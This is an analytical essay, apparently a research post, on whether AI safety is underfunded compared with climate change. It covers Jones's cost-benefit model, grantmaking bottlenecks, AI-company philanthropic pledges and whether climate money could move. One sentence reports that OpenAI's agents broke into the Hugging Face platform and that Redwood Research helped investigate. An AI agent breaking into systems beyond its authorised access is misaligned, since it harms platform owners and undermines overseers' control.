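| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

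He also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

#### Does the result hold up?

The main result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own numbers. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The likely reason for the mismatch is that the model's cost calculation includes only one of the ten years of spending.

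Counting all ten years, with the other assumptions unchanged, reduces the best level of spending at a 1% risk to zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%, and spending 1% of GDP a year requires a risk of about 2.6%. At a 5% risk, close to the median answer in surveys of AI researchers, the best level is about 8% of GDP a year. So Jones's conclusion that society should spend far more can still hold, but only if the risk is higher than he assumes or society gives some weight to future generations.

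The assumption about effectiveness matters just as much, and it is a guess. In the main version, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about one in nine million. Todd guesses that 10,000 people could lower it by one percentage point. If they each worked for 40 years at $350,000 a year, $1 billion would lower the risk by about one in 14,000, over 600 times as much.

Other economic work also favours spending more. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that even at a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe. That estimate is for removing the risk entirely, which no one claims to be able to do. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without any special weight on the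 distant future.

#### What share do we spend now?

Jones presents his results more cautiously than the 15.8% suggests. In slides from August 2025, he called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of American GDP, or $100 billion. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he suggested at least 1%, or more than $310 billion a year. The table compares these amounts with total AI safety spending, including companies' own work, and with the figures for climate.

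| | Current spending | Need | Gap | Share of need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, CPI's lowest estimate | $2.06 trillion (2025) | $6.2 trillion | $4.1 trillion | 33% |
| Climate, CPI's average scenario | $2.06 trillion (2025) | $9 trillion | $6.9 trillion | 23% |
| AI safety, Jones's $100 billion | $2.5–7.6 billion (2026) | $100 billion | About $95 billion | 2.5–7.6% |
| AI safety, 1% of US GDP | $2.5–7.6 billion (2026) | $310 billion | About $305 billion | 0.8–2.5% |
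| AI safety, 8.1% of US GDP | $2.5–7.6 billion (2026) | $2.5 trillion | About $2.5 trillion | 0.1–0.3% |

In every case, the gap between current and needed spending is larger in dollars for climate change. If AI safety needs 1% of American GDP, the climate gap is about 14 times as large, but climate spending is a third of what is needed and AI safety spending is at most a fortieth. AI safety's share of needed spending would be even smaller if other countries should also contribute, because the table compares the whole world's spending with what one country should pay.

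*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, puts the shortfall at more than a thousandfold. Measured against 1% of American GDP, the shortfall in 2026 is between 40-fold and 125-fold. It reaches a thousandfold only if one uses one of Jones's higher results or leaves out most of what companies spend on safety.

The two estimates also measure different kinds of need. CPI estimates the cost of reaching a fixed goal, without assessing whether the goal is worth that much. Jones estimates how much is worth spending, which may not be enough to solve the problem. A fixed goal might not make sense for AI. In the main version of Jones's model, no amount of money could reduce the risk to 0.4%, because half of the original 1% cannot be removed. The comparison supports the claim that AI safety has a smaller share of what it needs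 than climate change does, but not any particular ratio between the shares.

### Is a gap a reason to give?

One objection to judging spending against need is that nearly every cause has less than it needs. One person in 12 goes hungry, and billions lack safe drinking water. Knowing that a cause is underfunded therefore doesn't help a donor choose between causes. Charitable giving also tends to stay at about the same share of people's income, so a dollar raised by one charity would often have gone to another.

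This is a good objection to merely calling a cause underfunded. It is weaker against comparing the shares of needed funding that causes receive, since a cause with 1% of what it needs is clearly in a different position from one with 90%. But those shares depend on how ambitious the goal is. Climate change looks much better funded against countries' own pledges than against the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and a campaigner can make any cause look more neglected by choosing a harder goal.

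Judging neglectedness by results is even worse than judging it by what is needed, because a severe problem that nobody can solve would count as neglected forever, however much people spent on it. Some people use this standard when they say that climate change stays neglected until emissions fall.

A more serious problem is that a funding gap is a total, while a donor wants to know what the next dollar achieves. In the main version of Jones's model, AI safety is enormously underfunded, but returns hardly diminish over any realistic range of spending. Raising total spending from $1 billion to $100 billion would lower the value of the next dollar by only about 0.2%, because even $100 billion is tiny compared with a year's GDP. Someone who uses this model to show that AI safety is underfunded can't also claim that a donation does ten or a hundred times more good because the field is small. That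 claim assumes logarithmic returns, which the model doesn't have.

#### When a gap does matter

Funding gaps matter more when the benefits come only after spending passes a threshold. Suppose a town needs $100 million for a flood wall and has raised $60 million. An unfinished wall protects nobody, so the whole benefit depends on raising the missing $40 million. A donor who can give only $5 million needs to know whether others will supply the remaining $35 million.

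But a threshold can reverse the usual advice to fund the more neglected project. Suppose a second town has raised only $5 million for an identical wall. Its wall is more neglected, but a donor with $40 million should finish the first one.

Most of the benefit of cutting emissions doesn't depend on meeting a target, because each tonne kept out of the air does some good even if the world misses 1.5°C. The main exception is tipping points, where a little extra warming could set off large and irreversible changes. Nobody knows exactly where those points are, so each tonne avoided slightly lowers the chance of crossing one. Likewise, each addition to AI safety research slightly raises the chance of success, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of a problem of unknown difficulty.

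A gap is also useful evidence if it shows that good projects lack money. The climate totals are poor evidence of this because they come from models of what the world should build, not from lists of projects ready to start. Bhattacharya and colleagues say that a lack of suitable projects, creditworthy borrowers and capacity to absorb the money limits direct private investment from abroad at the upper end of their range. Investors have plenty to lend. Another $10 million for solar farms might therefore do little in a country with no projects ready, while the same money spent on preparing projects could do a lot.

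Adaptation may be a better case. The expert group says that every dollar spent on it brings at least $10 in benefits, but the world spent only $64 billion on it in 2024, and developing countries other than China will need about $400 billion a year by 2035. Investors understandably stay away, since a sea wall protects people who never pay for it. A donor would still want to know whether the unfunded projects are as good as the funded ones. But the tenfold return, far more than the funding gap, makes adaptation look like a good place to give. For AI safety, the equivalent evidence would be a list of strong proposals that funders had turned down for lack of money, which would be much more useful to a donor than a percentage of GDP.

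## Can AI safety use much more money well?

Coefficient Giving, AI safety's largest funder, turns down some good proposals. In September 2026 it said that its main constraint was staff time rather than money, and that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, the field's absorptive capacity, meaning how much new money it can use well in a given period, may matter more than how little it receives.

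Philanthropic giving to AI safety is on course to triple in 2026, which makes the year a reasonable test of whether the field can use much more money well. So far funders have managed to commit the money, but it is much too early to know how much good it has done.

### How a grant gets made

Some grants start with an application. A grantmaker vets the people and the plan, and at Coefficient usually needs active approval from just one colleague. Other grants renew or expand support for a group the funder already knows. Grants take longest when staff look for a gap in the field, outline a new organisation to fill it, search for a founder and help that person get started.

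Creating an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications and can fail at any step, for instance if the best founder won't leave a well-paid job. In September Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people who want to start AI safety organisations.

According to an essay in the newsletter The Counterfactual, there are only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers, and three investigators on Coefficient's technical team handled $140 million of grants in 2025, an average of about $47 million each.

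Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, argued in a forum post in May 2026 that a shortage of grantmakers had become the bottleneck. He expected a new hire to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient had closed one of its calls for proposals to free up staff and extended its hiring deadline because too few people applied.

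Those sums overstate the value of an extra grantmaker, because a late grant still does some good. Suppose a grant made next year does 80% as much good as the same grant now. Delaying $30 million in grants by a year then loses as much good as $6 million would do now. But if the funder is still short of staff next year, the delay continues, and after three years the grants have lost about half their value.

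### Why do good groups stay short of money?

One commenter found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The first three study or test AI systems, MATS trains researchers, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

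Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient rates highly might still be short of money. More money would help with only some of these.

| Reason | What would help |
|---|---|
| The group wants to depend less on Coefficient | Money from anybody else |
| It could do some good with more, but less per dollar than Coefficient requires | A lower standard |
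| It can use more money than it could at its last grant, and Coefficient can't reinvestigate every few months | More grantmakers, or a donor who knows the group |
| It is waiting in Coefficient's queue | The same |

Only the last two are a shortage of grantmakers. The first is a good reason for an independent donor to give, and the second is ordinary diminishing returns.

On the temporary grantmakers, Muehlhauser answered that his new hires would spend most of their time on strategy and on creating organisations, which need much more time and context than judging applications. This seems a fair answer, but it is also a sizeable concession, because if a sensible outsider can find decent grants in a month, the field can use more money now. But it can't quickly find many more grants as good as Coefficient's best.

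Coefficient's procedures were also part of the bottleneck. Between the spring and September, it shortened its investigations, removed approval steps and made larger grants. Its commitments in August exceeded those for all of 2025, which hiring alone could hardly explain.

### What did the larger budgets buy?

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that aims to scale up rigorous alignment research. At $350,000 per person a year, the grant would pay for about 90 people for five years, or about 30 if they need a lot of computing and each costs $1 million a year. Either number would noticeably enlarge a field that had roughly 600 technical staff in 2025.

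Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million over two years followed one of $36 million in November 2025. Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that this kind of expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

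Epoch AI's $68 million over three years is the easiest to compare with earlier support. It is more than double what Coefficient gave Epoch over the previous four years, so annual support rose at least 2.7-fold. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, so each dollar seems to buy about as much capacity as before.

The fastest grant was an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved it 12 days after the first conversation. According to Manifund, which runs a platform for small grants, ordinary applicants to Coefficient's open calls for training programmes and events wait up to three months for a decision.

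Resolution, Redwood and Epoch together account for nearly $300 million, equal to about 30% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Bigger grants are an efficient way to distribute money when staff are scarce, but they also allow total giving to grow much faster than the number of good projects.

#### Do these grants tell us the marginal return?

The field can hire and build with much more money than it had in 2024. There is some evidence that quality held up at an earlier stage of growth. The Counterfactual quotes Julian Hazell, a Coefficient grantmaker, as saying that his team roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year, while the distribution of impact per dollar "stayed about the same". If returns to money were logarithmic, tripling the grants should have reduced the good done by the next dollar to about a third.

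However, staff tripled along with the money, so Hazell's claim reflects the return to money and grantmakers together. A donor who supplies only money should expect a lower return. The team that chose the grants also estimated their impact, before most of the results were known. Coefficient itself calls the dollar figures a proxy and expects to keep turning down good proposals.

A field can also spend more by paying the same people more. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries, as well as for computing. If pay rose by $100,000 for each of 600 technical staff, the field would spend another $60 million a year without gaining any researchers. Some of this spending would be worthwhile, since higher pay can attract people from AI companies, but in a table of grants it would look the same as growth in the field.

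Spending more on AI safety does not necessarily reduce risk, and reductions in risk are very hard to measure. Independent researchers could rate the work that resulted from a sample of 2024 and 2026 grants, without seeing the dates or amounts. This would be a better test than comparing total spending. If the smallest and least certain grants of 2026 did as well as those of 2024, the case for giving more would be much stronger.

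### Could money go to something other than research?

The Counterfactual's essay argues that research can't absorb billions of dollars but that media and politics can, because film studios, advertisers and campaigns already know how to spend that much. Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign cost $1.1 billion. In 2025, by the essay's count, the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying, while the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000.

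That is a good argument that political work is neglected, but a weaker one that such work can use billions well, since an industry's ability to spend money doesn't show that the spending changes laws. The essay's example of an AI documentary with excellent reviews and about 64,000 ticket sales could support either side of that question. American law also bars charitable foundations from paying for election campaigns, so much of the available money can't be spent on them.

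Donors can also help governments test advanced AI models. Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026 to address gaps that included regulators' limited capacity for this testing. Those regulators have to rely on outside experts for some of their basic duties, so donors can help without waiting for a larger public budget.

### How much money is coming?

Most people now start from an estimate that Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, made in May 2026. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) adds up three pools of money that people had set aside or promised for charity.

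| Pool | Calculation | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | 220 |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their roughly 13% of a company worth $900 billion | 90 |
| Anthropic's employees | Their gifts and the company's matching gifts | 60 |
| **Total** | | **370** |

Ransohoff assumed that donors would want to spend 10% a year, or $37 billion. On average, foundations pay out 5–9%, and donor-advised funds, which donors pay into now and recommend grants from later, pay out 20–25%. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%, the total would be roughly $100 billion a year. She calls this intended spending, and doubts that there are yet enough organisations these donors would want to fund.

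The 10% looks high for the largest pool, the OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion. The Foundation recently granted about $1 billion in eight months, which is about 0.7% of its money a year. If it kept to that rate and the other two pools gave 10%, the total would be $16.5 billion rather than $37 billion. But the Foundation has only just started making large grants and may well speed up. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* calls 10% "not a crazy assumption", but stresses that everything depends on the valuations of two volatile companies.

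These figures cover every cause, including global health and animal welfare. If 5% of $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.9 billion a year, roughly what it already expects to receive in 2026. If 20% did, it would receive $7.4 billion.

#### A model of the bottleneck

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models both how much money arrives and how much the field can use. In the base case, annual funding for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays flat, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028. About $20 billion accumulates unused by 2032, and capacity catches up with funding in 2033.

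The model begins with $0.22 billion in 2025, less than half the actual total, and its figure for 2027 is less than half of what Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026. Either the field's capacity is growing much faster than Chuzeville assumed, or funders are already spending more than the field can use well. The general idea, that money can arrive in a year while capacity takes several years to build, doesn't depend on these numbers.

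#### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the charitable commitments and when the money could become available. The table values all the commitments at that price.

| Commitment | Billions of dollars at $83 a share | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 70 | No timetable |
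| Employees' pledged shares | 20 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match for employees | 46 | Depends partly on employees' gifts |
| Founders' pledges | 112 | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| **Total** | **248** | |

Ransohoff had counted $150 billion from Anthropic's founders and employees. If the OpenAI stake is still worth $220 billion, the three pools and the new fund now total nearly $470 billion. The stake's value is uncertain, since *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put it at about $130 billion in October.

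The Public Benefit Fund may do little for independent AI safety groups. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company will keep its AI safety research in-house, and gives help for workers who lose out from AI as an example of what the fund could support. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

The listing lets donors sell their shares eventually, but it doesn't make the value of their gifts steadier. Anthropic's shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November, and Fortune reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above the issue price. That rise added nearly $100 billion to the value of the commitments in 11 days, and a fall could remove it just as quickly. The gain is over 50 times what philanthropists are expected to give AI safety in 2026.

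### Can the field count on the pledges?

The founders' $112 billion is the least certain part. Anthropic's share prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided on the timing, amounts or recipients. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

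If the founders give half of what they pledged, spread it over 20 years and direct a fifth of it to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year from them, about as much as it received from all sources in 2025. But an organisation would be unwise to hire staff in the expectation of this money. In 2022 some people left their jobs to start AI safety projects when a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX offered large sums, and the exchange collapsed a few months later.

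#### Donors with a stake in the companies

Much of this money also comes from people whose wealth depends on the companies that AI safety groups are supposed to scrutinise. If an evaluator's report cut Anthropic's share price by 5%, the founders' pledged shares would lose $5.6 billion at the issue price, more than three times the field's expected giving in 2026. Even if no donor makes threats, an evaluator that gets most of its budget from Anthropic's staff might choose questions that are less awkward for the company. Donors might also sincerely prefer to fund research that helps companies build AI safely rather than campaigns to halt AI development.

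A conflict of interest can also arise when a funder has a stake in a rival of the company being investigated. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, invested early in Anthropic, and Coefficient funds Redwood, which investigated an incident at OpenAI. This isn't evidence that Redwood's work was biased. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, but the nonprofit presumably still has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

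Refusing all money from people who own shares in AI companies would be a mistake, since many of these donors care about AI risk and took it seriously before it was fashionable. A donor can reduce the conflict of interest by selling the shares before making grants and letting somebody else choose the recipients. A group that evaluates AI companies can limit how much of its budget comes from people with a stake in any one company. It can only realistically do this if it has other funders, so an independent donor's money is more valuable to it than the same amount from Anthropic's founders.

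### Money, people or time?

Experienced people now seem scarcer than money in most areas of AI safety. Suppose each research team needs one experienced leader and costs $4 million a year. If the field has 50 such leaders, it can spend $200 million a year on teams, and another $4 million would achieve little until someone finds a 51st leader.

More money can attract some of the people AI safety needs. According to The Counterfactual's essay, most senior researchers at the leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, so hiring 1,000 of them could cost $1 billion a year. But many of them would have to want to leave their jobs, and a good machine learning researcher may not be good at choosing grants or running an organisation. Strong candidates sometimes turn down Coefficient's offers, and it often fills fewer jobs than it planned.

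Time is the hardest constraint to overcome with more money, because a new organisation needs a year or two to hire and to learn what works, however large its first grant. Coefficient therefore thinks money given today is worth more than money given in two years, particularly if very powerful AI is only a few years away. It also wants the field to be ready before the new donors arrive.

An extra dollar can still do a lot of good if it pays for training, reaches a group waiting in a queue, or supports work that the large funders can't or won't fund. A donor who adds to Coefficient's budget should expect much less, because Coefficient's staff already have more money than they can easily spend.

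## Could climate money be moved to AI safety?

Most of the $2 trillion comes from people who are buying a car, a heat pump or a stake in a wind farm. If they decided not to buy, they would not give the money to a research group instead, so most of it could not be moved to AI safety, as people who quote the figure sometimes imply it could. Private donors could switch much more easily, but their giving to climate change equals less than 1% of climate finance, and there is little evidence that any of them has moved money to AI safety so far.

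### Who could move their money?

Households and companies that buy clean equipment mostly need what they are buying. A driver who decides against a $40,000 electric car will probably buy a petrol car, and a factory that cancels its solar panels will buy electricity from the grid. Neither decision frees much money for anything else.

Banks and investors want a return, which a research grant doesn't pay. McDonnell (2026), in *Data centers drive a surge in climate tech funding*, reports that demand from data centres is attracting new investors to climate technology, and quotes someone who calls them "tourists". If these investors leave climate technology, they will look for another investment rather than donate the money.

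Development banks lend for purposes that their member governments agree on. In June 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration, the World Bank dropped its overall target for 45% of its financing to have climate benefits, according to NRDC. Three of the bank's institutions still have targets of between 30% and 45%. Even if they drop these targets, the bank will presumably keep lending to development projects.

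Governments have more freedom to move climate money. Their international climate commitments bind them only loosely, and 1% of what they spent on low-emissions energy research in 2024 would be over four times the combined budgets of the British and American AI institutes. But when Britain made a large cut to its climate funding, the money didn't go to AI safety. In May 2026 it told the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, that it would halve the £1.6 billion it pledged in 2023. The £800 million it withdrew is 12 times the AI Security Institute's budget for 2025/26, and the government plans to cut that budget slightly in 2026/27. A government that wants to spend more on AI safety can also take the money from roads or defence, so there is no particular reason to take it from climate.

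Some foundations have promised their money to climate for years ahead. The Waverley Street Foundation has a mandate to spend $3.5 billion on climate by 2035, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How to Build a Climate Funding Strategy in the Age of Trump*. Jeff Bezos pledged $10 billion by 2030, and his Earth Fund has paid out a little over $2.4 billion, according to Lake's *Jeff Bezos pledged $10 billion for climate change*. The fund would have to give away about $1.9 billion a year to meet the deadline. Foundations with several programmes can move money more easily, because their boards can close one programme and open another.

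Individual donors can switch whenever they like, but most have probably never considered AI safety. Many give to an environmental charity because they care about its work, not because they compared it with others.

People can also switch from climate work to AI safety, but skills transfer less easily than money. Students have the most choice. A climate lobbyist could learn AI policy fairly quickly, while a specialist in offshore wind foundations would nearly have to start again.

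#### How much is movable?

A rough estimate requires guessing, for each group of donors, how much of their money is free to move and how much of that might move in a year. Half seems a reasonable guess for the free share of foundation money, since the Bezos and Waverley Street money alone could come to over $2 billion a year and some other foundations exist only to work on climate.

| | Climate giving, 2024, billions of dollars | Free to move | Share of this that might move | Amount that might move |
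|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5% | 0.15 |
| Individuals | 5.7–12.4 | 5.7–12.4 | 1% | 0.06–0.12 |
| **Total** | **11.7–18.4** | **8.7–15.4** | | **0.21–0.27** |

Donors are free to move the equivalent of 0.4–0.8% of 2024 climate finance, and might move the equivalent of about 0.01%. The 5% and 1% figures could easily be wrong by a factor of five. Even so, $200 million would have been a large addition to AI safety's $554 million in 2025.

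### What would 1% of foundation giving do?

If climate foundations moved 1% of their giving to AI safety, it would provide $60 million a year, enough to pay for about 170 people at $350,000 each. This would have raised philanthropic funding for AI safety by 11% in 2025, but would raise the $1.8 billion expected in 2026 by only 3%. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about $60 million to AI safety every three weeks in 2026.

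If returns are logarithmic, climate philanthropy would lose about 1.4% of the benefit of doubling its budget. In 2025, AI safety would have gained 15% of the benefit of doubling its own budget, and in 2026 it would gain about 5%. If a doubling is worth the same in both fields, the gain was ten times the loss in 2025 and is about three times the loss in 2026, so the case for moving this money has become much weaker.

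The effect on climate work depends on which grants the foundations cut. Clean electricity received $840 million from foundations in 2024, according to Menon and Dooley, so it could lose all $60 million and keep 93% of its foundation funding. But $60 million is over three quarters of what foundations gave each year to cut industrial emissions between 2019 and 2023. It is also twice what all right-of-centre American groups working on climate and clean energy were receiving in late 2024, by Founders Pledge's estimate. A foundation that cut its grants to those groups to fund AI safety would be taking money from work that is also neglected.

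### Has any climate money moved?

#### Bill Gates

Breakthrough Energy, the climate organisation founded by Bill Gates, cut its grants budget in February 2025 and closed its policy and advocacy office in March. Heatmap's *The Bill Gates Era of Climate Giving Has Ended* reports that more than three dozen people lost their jobs. The organisation kept its venture capital arm, so Gates still invested in clean energy companies. It later wound down Catalyst, a fund that helped new technologies reach their first commercial projects, according to Latitude Media's *The project finance vacuum left by the Catalyst fund's demise*.

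Gelles (2025) reported in the New York Times that Gates closed the policy office because he didn't expect his policy team to have much influence with Republicans in control of Congress and the White House.

In his October 2025 memo, *Three tough truths about climate*, Bill Gates calls for continued support for clean technology, but not at the expense of health and development. Many people nonetheless took the memo as a farewell to climate work. Worland (2025), in *There's More Than Meets the Eye in Bill Gates's Climate Memo*, reports him as saying he would accept an extra 0.1°C of warming to eradicate malaria. He also wanted to concentrate climate money on things like advanced nuclear power and cleaner manufacturing.

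Gates was therefore arguing for a shift from some climate work to global health and from some climate technologies to others. Nobody seems to have traced where the money saved at Breakthrough went, but there is no sign that it went to AI safety. His foundation did join a $1 billion, 15-year plan involving AI, but the plan is to build tools for social workers, public defenders and others rather than to reduce the risks from AI.

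#### Humanity AI

Ten American foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and committed $500 million over five years. At least two of them, the MacArthur and Packard foundations, also fund climate work, so this seems a more promising place to look for money moving from climate work to AI.

Humanity AI's $500 million commitment averages $100 million a year, but little of it seems to be for AI safety in the sense of preventing severe harm. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists democracy, education, culture, work and security as the priorities, and its examples under security are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit. The coalition's first pooled grants, in May 2026, totaled $8 million. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes grants for journalism, workers'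 rights and public discussions in libraries, among other things.

On a generous reading, two of Humanity AI's grants could count as AI safety: $500,000 for the Partnership on AI, where companies and researchers work together on AI's effects, and $500,000 for AI policy work at the Council on Foreign Relations. Together they make up an eighth of the $8 million. If the same share of the whole $100 million a year went to AI safety, it would add $12.5 million, or about 2% of the field's philanthropic funding in 2025. People who count discrimination and job losses as safety problems would include far more of the money.

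It is also unclear how much of the $500 million is new. The members promised "new investments", but they can make these through their own programmes as well as the pooled fund. MacArthur, for instance, announced $10 million of its own "aligned" grants. Ten philanthropies had already promised over $200 million for AI in the public interest while Kamala Harris was vice president, according to the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*. Some of the $500 million may continue that work.

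The MacArthur Foundation comes closest to being an example of a foundation moving from climate to AI. Its *New Work* shows that its Climate Solutions programme ends in 2026 and that its AI Opportunity programme began in 2025. But Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets* explains that Climate Solutions was one of several programmes that MacArthur always meant to end, and MacArthur had set the 2026 date before it launched AI Opportunity. MacArthur has also started programmes on local news and Native American self-determination. AI Opportunity is mainly about who benefits from AI at work, so even if climate money did pay for it, AI safety would have gained almost nothing.

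Packard doesn't appear to be leaving climate at all, since its president, Nancy Lindborg, is becoming chair of ClimateWorks' board.

#### Other retreats

The Bezos Earth Fund did not renew its three-year, $18 million grant to the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets. College of the Atlantic's *Jeff Bezos fund ends support for climate group* reports that the fund and the group said the grant ended as planned. Researchers and advisers familiar with the group worried that rich donors were abandoning causes President Trump disliked, but neither explanation involves AI.

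Some climate donors may still have switched to AI safety. A family that moves $10,000 a year from an environmental charity to an AI safety fund won't appear in the news. But a large shift should have left some trace by now, and the best-documented retreats from climate funding have other explanations.

### Do other donors fill the gap?

If a donor moves $60 million from climate to AI safety, total funding for each field may change by a different amount. Other climate donors may replace some of the money, or take the departure as a sign that they should leave too. AI safety funders may give less to groups that now have another supporter. The table gives three illustrations, in millions of dollars.

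| What other donors do | Climate | AI safety | Advantage needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −60 | +60 | 1 |
| Replace half the climate money, and give AI safety $20 million less | −30 | +40 | 0.75 |
| Take another $30 million out of climate, and give AI safety $20 million less | −90 | +40 | 2.25 |

The last column shows how many times as much good a dollar must do in AI safety as in climate for the move to be worthwhile. It excludes any good or harm that other donors do by moving money from or to other causes. If the two problems are equally large, a dollar does an estimated 1.6 to 3.3 times as much good in AI safety, depending on how quickly returns diminish. This estimate compares climate foundations' giving in 2024 with AI safety philanthropy in 2026. A move that causes other climate donors to leave could therefore do more harm than good.

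Breakthrough's closure had some of both effects. Founders Pledge gave an initial $3.5 million to keep some of the policy work going, and another $0.6 million that it labelled a "replacement grant". Some of the former staff founded a nonprofit called the Clean Economy Project (De Chant, 2025, *Bill Gates's old climate lobbyists launch a new firm*). But if three dozen staff cost $200,000 each, their jobs came to over $7 million a year, not counting Breakthrough's grants, so the new money probably replaced well under half of the lost spending.

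If Founders Pledge would otherwise have given its $4.1 million in replacement money to other climate groups, that money didn't make up for any of the overall loss in climate funding. But donors gave its climate fund $55 million in 2025, nearly half of everything the fund had ever received, and it still had $50 million available after the year's grants. The rescue may therefore have brought forward some spending that would have happened later.

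Some evidence suggests that climate donors can leave at the same time. Josh Freed of Third Way, a think tank that Breakthrough helped to fund, told Heatmap that donors often retreat from federal policy when power changes in Washington. But others are giving more. SEJ's *An Influx of Climate Cash* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that many big donors were backing away from climate while Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had announced $590 million in new environmental commitments, including about $285 million for the transition from fossil fuels. ClimateWorks's early evidence that total climate giving held steady or rose in 2025 suggests that new money roughly replaced what was lost, although it may not have gone to the same groups.

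Employers can often replace people too. If a climate analyst leaves for AI safety and her employer hires somebody 90% as good, climate work loses only a tenth of what she contributed, but it loses her whole contribution if nobody else can do the job.

### Should donors move money at the margin?

The case for moving a little money is that a foundation can choose which climate grants to end. It could cut grants for work that governments or companies would pay for anyway, and keep its grants for industry and other neglected areas. This would do less harm to climate efforts than cutting an average climate grant.

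If climate giving grows again, a foundation could also put part of the increase into AI safety while renewing all of its existing grants. Foundations' climate giving rose by about $1.4 billion in 2024, and $60 million is only 4% of that increase. Climate groups that would otherwise have received that part of the increase would still lose out.

Opponents of moving money worry most about losing expertise and trust. A climate group takes years to learn how an energy ministry works and to earn its officials' trust. If its main funder leaves, the staff disperse, and a later grant of the same size can't restore what the group had. Founders Pledge's *Robust to Risk* calls this the hardest time for explicit climate policy in at least a decade, so experienced advocates may be unusually valuable now.

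Supporters of moving the money can answer part of this objection by proposing that donors withdraw gradually. MacArthur's grantees knew years ahead that its climate programme would end, whereas Breakthrough's had only weeks between the cut to its grants budget and the closure of its policy office. Notice gives groups time to look for other funders, though there may not be any. A prominent donor's departure can also do political damage, even if the money can be replaced. Worland reports that Trump cheered Gates's memo, although Gates had not called for an end to climate spending.

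Another objection is that climate aid is already falling. Public climate finance from developed to developing countries fell by $3.7 billion in 2024, and NRDC reports that total foreign aid will probably fall by another 6.9% in 2026, after a record drop in 2025. Lindborg says there is "no possibility" of philanthropy filling the gap in aid.

Her remark can support either side. If philanthropy can't fill the gap, climate donors shouldn't try to replace every lost aid programme, and $60 million would have covered less than 2% of the fall in public climate finance in 2024. That fall was only 3.4%, so if returns are logarithmic, it made the next climate dollar about 3.5% more valuable, which hardly affects a comparison with AI safety. But some funds were cut by much more. A donor who knows of a good project that lost its funding because of Britain's cut to the Green Climate Fund has a much stronger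 reason to keep giving to climate work.

The best argument against moving climate money to AI safety is that AI safety has a richer source of funding. Nan Ransohoff estimates that fortunes from Anthropic and OpenAI could fund $37 billion a year of philanthropy, and $60 million is less than 0.2% of that. Most of these donors probably wouldn't have given the money to climate, so AI safety can grow without taking much from climate work. It makes sense for AI safety fundraisers to ask Anthropic's employees before they ask a climate foundation.

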